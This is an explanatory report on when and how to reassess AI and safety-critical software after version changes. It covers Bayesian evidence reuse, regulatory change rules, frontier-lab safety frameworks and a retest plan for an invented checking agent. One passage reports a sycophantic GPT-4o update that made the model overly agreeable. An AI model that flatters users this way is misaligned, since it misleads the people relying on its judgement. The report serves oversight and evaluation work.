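Suppose an assessor is certain that the new version, B, is no worse than the old version, A, and has a full probability distribution for A's error rate. Littlewood and colleagues show that using this distribution as B's prior becomes optimistic once B starts to pass tests, even though it gives B no credit for being better than A.

As a simplified example, suppose there is a 90% chance that A's error rate is 0.0001 and a 10% chance that it is 0.01. If B has the same distribution, 1,000 demands without a failure almost rule out the 0.01 rate, because a version with that rate would nearly always have failed by then. B's expected error rate falls to about 0.0001.

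Even if B is no worse than A, its rate may differ from A's. If A's rate is 0.01, B's could be 0.0011. A version with that rate has a one-in-three chance of passing all 1,000 demands, so the tests are much weaker evidence against it than against a rate of 0.01. Allowing for this raises B's expected rate by 40%, to 0.00014.

The error grows with more testing. In one of the paper's examples, the old system's failure probability averages about 0.001. After 100,000 successes by the new system, its worst-case expected failure probability is 0.000026. Ordinary updating from the old distribution gives 0.000009, about a third of that.

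The least favourable prior also depends on the question. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, look for the lowest probability that software will handle its next m demands correctly. This requires a different prior from the one used to set a limit on the failure probability. A site that reuses one least favourable prior for every calculation may therefore get optimistic results.

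### Which changes count as improvements

The claim that "the new system is no worse" can rest on very different arguments. Salako and colleagues describe several and show that seemingly similar beliefs can support different conclusions. Four of these arguments have counterparts at the invented site.

| Argument | Example at the site | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Better methods produced the new system | The provider releases a new model version | Even good methods sometimes produce a bad system |
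| Engineers removed known faults | They repair the drawing search | The repair may add a fault |
| The new system adds an independent safeguard | A second checker can return orders that the agent passed | The safeguard may interfere with the agent |
| Real use is easier than the test was | The test contained extra unusual jobs | The site may have misjudged which jobs are hard |

The strongest argument is based on the safeguard. If the second checker can only return orders, every omission that gets through the new system would also have got through the old one, so the new miss rate can't be higher than the old one, whatever that was, unless the design is faulty.

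A deliberately hard test works in a similar way. If the agent misses 0.5% of omissions on routine jobs and 5.5% on unusual ones, a test with equal numbers of each gives a miss rate of 3%. In real use, where 10% of jobs are unusual, the rate is 1%. Passing the hard test therefore supports a claim about real use, if the agent handles each type of job the same way in both settings.

Most model updates depend on the argument from better methods, which is only that newer models usually beat older ones. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) explains that, under this argument, confidence in the new system first rises and then falls as the old system's clean record grows. A very long clean record suggests that the old system was exceptionally good, so an ordinary successor is less likely to match it.

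Their solution applies when the argument is equally strong whatever the old system's true failure probability, as with the added safeguard. They call this unconditional improvement. In that case, more evidence about the old system never reduces confidence in the new one. But if the new system has not been used, even an unlimited failure-free record for the old one cannot raise confidence in the new one above the assessor's confidence in the change.

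This lets us calculate how much testing a perfect history could save. Suppose the site is 90% confident that a safeguard did no harm, the old system has an unlimited clean record, and the engineers' goal was an error rate of 0.00001. The site wants 95% confidence that the new system's rate is below 0.001, so the odds must rise from 9:1 to 19:1. Each clean demand multiplies the odds by about 1.00099, so the site needs about 750 clean demands. That is a quarter of the 3,000 it would need without the old record, although the two calculations define confidence differently.

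### When clean tests stop helping

An assessor may doubt that the tests are independent, as well as doubting the update. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model tests in which one result affects the next. The model has two unknowns, the overall failure probability x and the probability λ that one failure is followed by another. If the tests are independent, λ equals x. If λ is 1, the system either fails every test or passes them all, so the chance of a clean record is 1 − x however many tests are run. Software that fails 1 time in 1,000 would then have a 99.9% chance of passing a million tests.

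In the examples, assessors put a 5% probability on positive correlation between tests. As tests without failures accumulate, their worst-case confidence in a low failure probability rises, peaks and then falls towards zero.

A simplified example shows how this happens. Suppose there are three possibilities for version B:

- An 85% chance that it is good, with an error rate of 0.0001, and the audit detects its failures.
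- A 10% chance that it is poor, with a rate of 0.001, and the audit detects its failures.
- A 5% chance that it is poor and the audit never detects a failure.

| Demands without a detected failure | Probability that B is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 3,000 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 86% |
| 30,000 | 46% |

At first, the clean record is evidence against a poor version that the audit would have caught. But even a good version should fail about three times in 30,000 demands. If the auditors have found nothing by then, the audit most likely doesn't work. Salako and Zhao mention two ordinary causes: test cases that are too easy and failures that nobody detects.

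One detected failure can therefore be reassuring. If auditors found exactly one failure in 10,000 demands, the probability that B is good would rise from 86% to over 99.9%, because the audit can evidently detect failures and a poor version would have failed about ten times. A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), also finds cases in which some failures support more confidence than none. Usually, though, each extra failure greatly increases the testing needed.

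They find that a clean record doesn't eventually undermine confidence if the software may have no faults, since faultless software would also never fail. Like the floor at 0.001, this possibility helps with simple protection systems but not with software that uses machine learning. The site could instead plant known omissions among the orders auditors review and count how many the auditors find.

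### Waymo's miles

Waymo, the driverless-car company, publishes crash rates for the miles its cars have driven without a human driver and compares them with rates for human drivers. Waymo's rates combine miles from many software releases, which is close to giving every old mile a weight of 1.

One reason to pool evidence across versions is that serious crashes are rare. Human driving in the United States led to about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) cites a RAND Corporation calculation that a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it matches this rate. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks, each release covers 24 million miles, less than a tenth of that distance. Without some pooling,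 the company could not show that any release was as safe as human drivers.

Zhao and colleagues also give a technical reason why a car's accident rate may stay roughly constant while its main software changes. The car may have a separate safety system, built without machine learning, that stops it when the main software fails, and the rate may hold steady if that system prevents most accidents. They treat this only as a first approximation, because each update can change which failures the safety system has to handle. One earlier study found that accident rates for driverless cars appeared constant over time, but Zhao and colleagues don't think that is enough to justify assuming a constant rate.

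Pooling is appropriate for some questions. Total crashes divided by total miles shows how the fleet has performed, however often the software changed. Any bad releases count in proportion to the miles they drove, so the figure measures the company's whole process of releasing and correcting software. A city needs that figure to judge whether the service has been safer than human drivers, but a manager deciding whether to keep yesterday's release on the road needs a different one.

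Pooling a new version's miles with old ones can hide a sudden deterioration from the manager. Suppose earlier releases had 100 crashes in 100 million miles, and the new one has 20 in its first 10 million. The crash rate has doubled, but the pooled rate rises only from 1.00 to 1.09 per million miles. Pooling could also hide a rise in crashes after a move to a new city or to faster roads.

Zhao and colleagues calculated what an assessor must assume about an update in order to pool evidence from before and after it. Their assessor starts out 90% confident that the first version is a hundred times safer than human drivers. The assessor then needs only 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% confident that this version is at least as safe as human drivers. After an update, the number of further miles needed for the same claim depends on how confident the assessor is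 that the new version is no worse.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

In this model, treating old and new miles alike is correct only if the assessor is certain that the update did no harm. One percentage point of doubt adds 19 million miles to the requirement, which takes the example fleet almost five weeks and leaves about a week before the next release. If the assessor is only 80% confident that the update did no harm, the new version needs more miles than the first did, because the assessor's original 90% belief was about the first version, and the only belief about the second is that it is probably no worse.

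A company could also project a trend instead of averaging past data. Zhao and colleagues had earlier fitted trend models to 51 months of Waymo data on disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the software. They recommend these models for planning future tests but not for judging safety. Drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily or miss a real danger, and they may become less alert as the software improves. A downward trend also doesn't mean that every release is better than the last. If the newest release is worse, the model won't reflect it until failures occur.

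### How evidence ages

Evidence about a version loses some value gradually as the work changes, and far more all at once when an update replaces that version.

A site that knows its mix of cases can calculate the gradual loss. Suppose 10% of 3,000 clean demands were unusual jobs, and that share later rises to 30%. In the worst case, the agent is perfect on routine jobs and any failures are on unusual ones. The 300 unusual jobs in the test rule out a miss rate above 1% for that type, so the overall rate in the new mix could be as high as 0.3 × 1%, or 0.3%. A clean test of 1,000 demands in the new mix would give the same upper limit. The site can therefore divide its number of clean demands by the largest factor by which any job type's share of the work has grown. If a type of job did not appear in the test, the record provides no evidence about it, and the site has to test it separately.

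In the next example, the site finishes a test of 3,000 clean demands and does no further audits.

| Month | Event | Clean demands that still count for the version in service |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The test of version A ends, with 10% unusual jobs | 3,000 |
| 3 | Unusual jobs reach 12% | 2,500 |
| 6 | An overhaul raises them to 15% | 2,000 |
| 7 | The overhaul ends and they return to 10% | 3,000 |
| 8 | Version B replaces A | 0 |

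The loss during the overhaul reverses when the old mix of work returns, unlike an operator's lost skill, which doesn't come back by itself.

When B replaces A, B's own count starts at zero. A's record is still evidence that A was good, but to apply it to B, the site has to state how confident it is that B is no worse, and why. That confidence limits how much A's record can contribute before B has been tested, and it shrinks with every further update. If each update independently has a 90% chance of doing no harm, the chance that none did harm is 81% after two updates, 59% after five and less than half after seven.

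The same reasoning applies to a new prompt, a different drawing search or a rewritten memory store, although the site may have more reason to trust a change it made itself. If the site adds a safeguard that can only return orders, it can justify relying on far more of the old record than if the provider replaces the model.

The site can't wait for 3,000 clean demands before it uses each new version. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, show how to reach a more modest level of confidence before a system is used extensively. Staged releases are based on the same reasoning. Clean demands in that early period count towards B's own record.

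If B turns out worse and the provider still offers A, going back to A with the same scaffold and memory store makes A's old record valid again, with adjustments only for changes in the work and the serving stack.

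## When existing rules require a changed system to be reassessed

The invented site can decide how much of version A's record to carry over to version B. Companies that run reactors or sell medical devices have less freedom, because regulators and standards limit the changes they can make without a new assessment. Rules for human operators mostly require reassessment at set intervals, as with requalification, while rules for equipment and software mostly require it after a change. The table compares five sets of rules.

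| Rules | What counts as a change | Who decides first | What evidence is due | What old evidence still counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear rule (10 CFR 50.59) | A change to the plant or its procedures that affects a design function | The plant's owner | A written evaluation, or a licence amendment if the change meets any of eight criteria | The existing safety analysis, where the change does not affect it |
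| IEC 61508, for software with a record of past use | A new software version, different hardware or a different pattern of use | The company that relies on the record, then its assessor | New failure-free operation, or a reason why the old record still applies | Records from the same version, hardware and use |
| US change plans for AI medical devices | A modification that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The regulator, in advance, for planned changes | The tests set out in the plan | The original authorisation |
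| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or the system's purpose | The system's provider | A new conformity assessment | Tests of anything the change does not affect |
| EU code of practice, most advanced models | A change that undermines the case for accepting the model's risks | The model's developer | An updated report to the EU's AI Office | Results from a comparable model that passed a full assessment |

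### Nuclear plants: eight criteria

A US reactor's licence depends on a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, its procedures and the accidents it can withstand. *Changes, tests, and experiments* (10 CFR 50.59) lets the plant's owner make some changes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Under this rule, a change is any modification, addition or removal that affects a design function, the way people perform or control it, or an evaluation showing that it will work. The procedures in the report include the operator actions and response times that the analysis assumes, so a new procedure can be a change even if the equipment stays the same.

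The owner must apply for a licence amendment if the change meets any of eight criteria. They fall into four groups:

- More than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident, or in the likelihood or consequences of a malfunction (four criteria).
- The possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a new result (two criteria).
- A breach or alteration of a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material.
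- A departure from the method of analysis that supports the plant's design or safety case.

The owner also needs an amendment if the change affects the technical specifications in the licence. For any other change, the owner writes an evaluation explaining why none of the criteria applies and sends the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The NRC may therefore first read about a change almost two years after it happened.

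Suppose the invented site were a nuclear plant whose safety report described the checking of work orders. Version B misses half as many omissions as version A, so it meets the frequency criteria. But suppose B stops responding when the drawing server fails, and the site's software then releases the whole day's orders unchecked. If the report covered only single missed omissions, this malfunction has a new result, and the owner needs an amendment even though B makes fewer errors on an ordinary day.

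The rule does not define "minimal" numerically. NEI 96-07, the industry guidance that the NRC endorses, treats an increase in the likelihood of a malfunction as more than minimal if it exceeds a factor of two. The update from version B to version C in the first example raised the miss rate from 1% to 1.5%, so it would fall within that limit. The owner compares each change with the safety report as updated for earlier changes, so the baseline moves. Three updates that each raised the miss rate by half would more than triple it, even though each stayed below the limit.

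On the criterion for methods, NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed revision of the rules, cites a 1997 staff finding that owners can't judge a change by comparing results from two different methods. They have to analyse the plant before and after the change with the same valid method. Comparing results from different methods is also a common problem in AI testing. If the site tested version A on last year's orders and version B on an easier set, the difference between their scores would partly reflect the difference between the tests.

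### IEC 61508: one record for one version

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, and each level has a range of permitted failure probabilities. For existing software, an annex gives the amount of failure-free use that would support each level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces these figures, which are guidance and not a requirement.

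| Level | Permitted failure probability per demand | Clean demands for 95% confidence | Clean demands for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 300 | 460 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 300,000 | 460,000 |

These figures follow from the formula for clean demands, with a margin. For SIL 2, 3,000 clean demands rule out a failure probability above 0.001, which is the lowest value in the permitted range and a tenth of the highest. The site would need 15 months to reach the 4,600 demands required for 99% confidence.

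A count of operating hours is valid only for the software version on which it was recorded. Daniels and Tudor list the conditions: the same software version on the same hardware, an identical operational profile, and an effective system for recording faults. After any software change, including a bug fix, the count starts again unless somebody can justify keeping the earlier data. A program that ran for 10,000 hours without a failure and one that failed ten times and was repaired ten times may both have no known faults, but the repaired program is more likely to contain undiscovered ones.

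IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), a supplement on reused software, sets even stricter conditions for "proven-in-use" claims, which it allows only for safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 and 2. The company must document the input combinations, execution sequences and timing that the claim covers, and these must have occurred in past use with the same relative frequency as in the intended use. The processor, memory and pattern of demands must also be identical in both uses. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2021) includes records of firmware revisions in the evidence, so changes to a device's low-level software are also relevant to the claim.

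A hosted language model could hardly meet these conditions. Planners write orders in free text, so the site can't list every combination of inputs. IEC suggests dividing the inputs into mathematical classes. The site could sort its orders into routine and unusual jobs, but a single word may lead the agent to handle two routine orders differently. The site also can't show that the hardware is identical when the provider runs the same model on three kinds of chip.

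Daniels and Tudor object to the whole statistical approach, even for ordinary software. They give the example of a program that runs correctly 65,535 times and then fails on the next run because a counter overflows. A long clean record therefore doesn't show that the next run will succeed, and they want evidence that software is safe before it enters service. This kind of failure is less of a threat for a language model that starts each order in a fresh session, because one order can't affect the next. The example applies much more to an agent with a memory store, whose notes build up from order to order.

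The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, applies until the third is published. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. According to IEC, the draft brings the conditions for reused software into the main standard and extends them to the two most demanding levels of software quality. Another draft part adds explanations and examples to the revised annex on past use, and IEC scheduled voting on it to close on 13 November 2026.

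### Medical devices: approval before the change exists

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer normally has to file a new submission with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. AI developers may want to retrain their software several times a year, so the FDA lets them submit a predetermined change control plan. The FDA can then authorise the changes in advance as part of the first application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024). It issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and a further final version in August 2025.

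One device with such a plan is Caption Guidance, which helps people without specialist training to take ultrasound images of the heart. The software analyses the image and gives the user directions for moving the probe. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, and the agency's 2021 action plan on medical AI highlighted its use of a predetermined change control plan. The process has five steps, and the ultrasound examples below only illustrate what a plan could contain.

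1. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make. For ultrasound guidance, it might plan to retrain the software on scans from more patients.
2. It writes a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change. This could specify which new scans it will use, which scans it will keep aside for the test, and what share of the resulting images cardiologists must accept.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks. Retraining might help with one group of patients and make the guidance worse for another, so the protocol would need a separate result for each group.
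4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the aim is to ensure that the device stays safe and effective without a further submission for each planned change.
5. The manufacturer makes the change and runs the agreed tests. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it under the plan. If it fails, or if the change goes beyond the plan, the ordinary rules apply.

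Under the plan, the regulator accepts a test in advance, and the result of that test replaces a separate regulatory decision on each version. This also makes it harder for a manufacturer to choose a convenient pass mark after seeing the results. But the FDA still has to judge in advance whether the test will detect the harm a change might do. A plan also does not cover every modification, and the guidance sets out when one still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

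The method suits a manufacturer that trains its own software better than one that uses another company's language model. Caption Guidance's developer could say in advance which scans it would add. A customer of Anthropic or OpenAI can't say how the next version will differ, so its plan could specify the test but could hardly specify the change. The invented site could still follow part of the method by setting the test and the pass mark before the provider announces version B.

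### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its strictest requirements on high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or protect the electricity supply. The provider, normally the company that develops the system or has it developed, must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements such as those for accuracy, robustness and human oversight. After a substantial modification, the system counts as new and must be assessed again.

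*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, quotes the definition of "substantial modification" in Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act. A change after release is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. An improvement can also qualify, because the definition does not depend on whether the system got worse.

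The law's explanatory text suggests a lower threshold for reassessment. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a new assessment is appropriate when a change, such as a new operating system or software architecture, "may affect" compliance. Replacing the system's language model would nearly always meet that threshold.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a vendor that sells a retailer a system for ranking job applicants, then replaces the general-purpose model inside it with a newer version. The replacement significantly changes the accuracy of the rankings. Whether it counts as a substantial modification, and so requires a new assessment, depends on whether the first assessment anticipated such an update. Providers can therefore choose a broad first assessment, which costs more but covers more later changes, or a narrow one, which costs less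 at first but may mean paying for another assessment after an update.

A vendor that needs a new assessment may not have to repeat every test. Schnurr cites the Commission's *Blue Guide* on product rules, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests of aspects that a modification does not affect. This is easy to apply to a machine with a new guard and an unchanged motor, but harder with a language model, because retraining adjusts weights that many tasks share. GPT-5 Mini's grades under one prompt fell while those under another rose, and nobody could have known beforehand which result could be kept without retesting.

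The Act treats planned learning more leniently. If a system continues to learn in service, changes that the provider predetermined and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. In principle this resembles the FDA's change plans. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that this approach can work for deep learning, because nobody can generally predict what training on new data will do before seeing the data. They know of no technique that limits how far a model's behaviour can change with a given amount of further training, and are sceptical that one will appear soon.

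They also distinguish between a model and the system around it. They argue that when a chatbot stores facts about a user, the system may have changed, but the model has not, because only the text it receives is different. On this view, the site's agent could store a thousand notes and still contain the same model. But its miss rate might have doubled, so the provider of a high-risk system would have to ask whether the notes affect compliance.

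A rule that applies to one system at a time can miss the effect of a change on other systems. Schnurr describes a hospital in which one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second uses the estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set the alarm threshold on the ward. The provider of the first system recalibrates it on newer patients, under a plan declared in advance, and the system becomes more accurate for elderly people. A "high-risk" score now means something slightly different, so the other two systems receive inputs outside the range their makers validated. The ward alarm can get worse even though nobody has changed it, and there may have been no substantial modification to any of the three systems.

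These rules do not bind anyone yet. The EU published a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 24 July 2026, and it took effect three days later, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the high-risk requirements to two dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Requirements apply from |
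|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as recruitment, education and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market on the relevant date stay exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that has sold one unit of a system by then can keep selling identical units. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly.

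The exemption gives companies a reason to leave old systems unchanged. This helps keep old evidence relevant, but it is bad if the new version is safer. The exemption may not last long for systems built on a hosted model. Suppose a power company starts using a work-order checker in November 2027 with a model released that month. If the provider retires the model after 18 months, the company must switch to another in May 2029. The amended law does not specify whether replacing the model in an otherwise unchanged system is a significant design change. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification when Schnurr wrote in June 2026.

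### General-purpose models and the EU code of practice

The rules for high-risk systems depend on an intended purpose, which a general-purpose model does not have. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties under the AI Act. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, everything a developer builds on one large pre-training run counts as the same model. A year of post-training can therefore produce several versions, as this report uses the term, without producing a legally new model. Another company that modifies the model counts as the developer of a new one if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training computation.

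Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a test based on behaviour, which measures a model's level in four cognitive domains before and after a modification and adds up the absolute differences. If the total exceeds a threshold, which they leave to policymakers, the model counts as new. Because the test adds the differences, small steps in the same direction accumulate. Three updates that each raise one ability by 2 points produce a distance of 6 from the original. A developer therefore can't avoid the threshold by splitting a large change into small ones, as long as each comparison goes back to the last fully assessed model.

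Developers of the most advanced models, those with what the Act calls systemic risk, can show that they comply by following a code of practice from July 2025. A developer that signs the code writes a report for the EU's AI Office explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report when it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The code's examples include further post-training, new tools, more computation per answer, new uses of the model, serious incidents and better evaluation methods. If the developer plans the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed model.

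The code also requires a developer to update the report for its most capable models on the market at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model is less than a month away, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has passed a full assessment. A model can qualify as similarly safe or safer if it creates no materially different risks and its scores on relevant quick benchmarks are no higher than the earlier model's, apart from negligible differences. The developer can then use the earlier model's results in place of much of a new assessment.

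### What triggers a new assessment at three AI companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a public policy on how they test for dangerous capabilities and what protections they apply. The main concerns are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. The first versions of these frameworks all based their testing schedules partly on effective compute, the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. The 2025 versions rely more on judgement.

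| Framework | Trigger in the first version | Trigger in the 2025 version | When earlier results may stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, May 2025) | Four times the effective compute, or three months | A gain on risk-related tests equal to four times the effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | Until the model reaches either limit |
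| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) | Twice the effective compute | A new frontier model for release, an agent that substantially extends what AI can do, an unexpectedly large gain from a small update, or a significant change in deployment | While the old reports still reasonably apply |
| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3, September 2025) | Six times the effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning | The first external release of a new frontier model, or a later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | For later versions without such gains |

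Only Anthropic kept a time limit. It uses six months of calendar time because it has no precise way to measure the combined effect of smaller improvements to training and prompting. OpenAI's framework is the clearest about changes in deployment. If the company released a model's weights or let customers fine-tune it, the same model could suddenly become more dangerous, and the old report on its safeguards would no longer apply.

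Anthropic revised its policy again in February 2026. Under version 3, the company publishes risk reports every three to six months that cover its models together. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it explains how that model changes the analysis. This is closer to the EU code's six-monthly update than to a fixed limit on capability.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.1, in which Anthropic reported its tests of the model, shows how Anthropic applied the earlier limits. Anthropic stated that Opus 4.1 had reached neither limit relative to Opus 4, the last model to have gone through a comprehensive assessment, so the policy did not require a new one. Anthropic still ran a set of automated tests on the new model and kept the stricter protections it had introduced with Opus 4. It released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and Opus 4.1 on 5 August, 75 days later, so anyone can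 confirm that less than six months had passed. The other limit depends on the company's own estimate of effective compute, which outsiders can't check in the same way.

The card is consistent with the policy. It also shows the advantage of comparing each model with the last one that had a full assessment. If Anthropic had compared each version only with the previous release, many small gains might have added up without any single comparison reaching the limit, as with the moving baseline in the nuclear rule.

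### Thresholds that look in one direction

All three frameworks require reassessment mainly when a model has become more capable, so a version that has become less reliable can pass without a new assessment. Version C's small loss of accuracy on one site's drawings, for example, is not a gain in any dangerous capability. Under the EU code's exception, lower benchmark scores even make it easier for a model to count as similarly safe. This is sensible for weapons and cyberattacks, since a less capable model gives an attacker less help, but a less capable checker misses more omissions.

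OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o ten days after publishing version 2 of its framework. The update made the model more agreeable but not dangerously more capable, so the framework's thresholds were of little use. OpenAI then changed its release process, promising to treat behaviour problems, including unreliability and deception, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence comes from testers' impressions rather than numbers. This makes reliability part of the decision, but OpenAI has not published a limit, so outsiders can't tell how large a loss of reliability would block a release.

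Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise a related weakness in their own proposal. Two versions can have the same capability profile and still give different answers to individual questions, as long as they get a similar share right at each level of difficulty. The alternative is to compare the answers one by one. One measure they describe corrects the agreement between two models for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

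Versions A and B agreed on 97.4% of the 1,000 defective orders in the earlier table. Two models with the same accuracies but unrelated errors would agree on 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.01, or 97.04%. This gives κ = 0.12, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A and B have nearly the same overall scores, but their errors have little in common. A rule based only on capability would treat them as nearly the same checker.

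They still prefer capability profiles for general-purpose models, because comparing individual answers would require either a narrow set of tasks, which would be weak evidence about the model as a whole, or an enormous collection of benchmarks. They suggest that profiles could later include propensities (how a model tends to behave) as well as capabilities. Their argument is fair for a developer with millions of customers, but it leaves people who know which tasks matter, such as those at the invented site, to detect lost successes themselves.

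The rules for finished systems are better suited to this. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, the FDA can require a performance test for each planned change, and the nuclear criteria directly mention the likelihood of a malfunction. But these rules put the duty on the company that supplies or runs the system. That company may depend on a developer that considers the update too small to assess. If the developer sends requests to a new version under an old name, the company may not know there is a change to evaluate.

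### When reassessment delays a repair

Stricter triggers have a cost, because a faulty system stays in service while its owner assesses the repair. Suppose a fault raises the agent's miss rate from 1% to 3%, and a fix is ready. Over a 60-day review the agent would read 600 defective orders and miss 18. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the fix restores the 1% rate and a 10% chance that it makes things much worse, with a miss rate of 10%. If the site installs it immediately, the expected number of misses over the same 60 days is

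0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 60 = 11.4

Installing the fix at once is better on average, but it has a 10% chance of causing 60 misses. The site can reduce that risk by auditing the first ten days. A miss rate of 10% would produce about ten misses among 100 defective orders, so the site would almost certainly notice and could return to the faulty but less harmful version. The bad outcome then causes about 25 misses, and the expected total falls to about 8. The best choice in this example is to release the fix quickly, test it, and be ready to reverse it. The site has to prepare the test and the reversal before the fault occurs.

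Regulators have answered this objection in several ways. Schnurr notes that the *Blue Guide* lets companies treat software updates and repairs as maintenance, as long as they do not affect compliance. He also cites draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of connected products. Under that draft, whether an update is routine or substantial depends on whether it introduces new threats, makes new attacks possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. A patch that only closes a security hole would usually be routine. Under the AI Act, a provider can anticipate certain repairs in the first assessment, and a return to the version originally assessed should be among the easiest to justify.

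The EU code requires developers to finish their assessment before releasing a planned change only if the change materially undermines the case for accepting the model's risks. Most safety fixes strengthen that case, but a developer may not know which kind of change it has made. Anthropic, believing it had fixed a fault in its serving stack, removed an old workaround and exposed a worse fault.

The NRC concedes part of the objection. Its rule requires an amendment before an owner switches to a method of safety analysis that the agency has not approved for that purpose, even if the new method is more accurate. The NRC now says that this discourages better technology and takes up owners' and the agency's time with requests that "enhance, rather than degrade, safety analysis quality". It proposes to approve an owner's programme for validating methods. The owner could then adopt new methods that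 meet the programme's standards. The agency would still approve a separate programme for each application, because reactors and calculations differ too much for one general process to cover them all.

The proposal would also let owners use a probabilistic risk assessment to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents or the likelihood of malfunctions. They would calculate how much the change raises the chance of reactor core damage and of a large early release of radioactive material. The risk model would have to cover the change fully, and the NRC would have to have accepted the model in an earlier application. The plant would also have to keep its safety margins and its independent layers of protection.

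For a conventional pump, this could replace an argument about the word "minimal" with a calculation. For a language model, the calculation would need the new version's error probability, which the owner has almost no data to estimate on the day of an update. A risk model that still used the old version's error probability would show no increase in risk.

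## How to retest a model after a version change

On the invented site, the update from version B to version C raised the agent's miss rate from 1% to 1.5%. Suppose the site went back to B, and the provider now offers version D and plans to retire B. B's record is weak evidence about D, so the site has to test D on orders the site itself handles, whether or not a regulator requires it. In engineering, revalidation means gathering new evidence that a changed system still meets its required error rate.

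The site could combine four tests:

- A format check runs 200 varied orders through the whole system, to confirm that the software can read the answers and sends refusals and timeouts to a person.
- A severe-error set contains 300 orders that lack an isolation whose absence could kill someone. Any miss stops the release until engineers have found the cause.
- A paired test gives the same defective orders to the old and new versions and compares their verdicts. The short form uses 3,800 orders and the full form 10,500.
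- In a shadow run, the new version reads live orders alongside the old one, but its verdicts have no effect.

Planners write only ten defective orders a day, too few for these tests. Staff can make more by copying the 490 complete orders written each day and deleting one isolation from each copy. Three weeks of complete orders are enough for the full paired test. Planted omissions may be easier to spot than real ones, so the test should also include every real omission the site has found.

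### A retest for each kind of change

No standard sets minimum retests for such an agent. The table is a proposal for the invented site.

| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| Prompt edit | Format check, severe-error set and short paired test |
| Tool change | A test of the tool alone, the severe-error set, and a short paired test on orders that need the tool |
| Serving change | A format check every day for a week, the severe-error set, and a short paired test if verdicts change more than they normally do between runs |
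| Memory reset | Severe-error set, and a short paired test with half its orders on equipment in the old notes |
| Update within a model family | Format check, severe-error set, full paired test, two-week shadow run, staged release and a retest of supervisors |
| New model family | The same, after engineers adapt the prompt on separate orders, and with a four-week shadow run |

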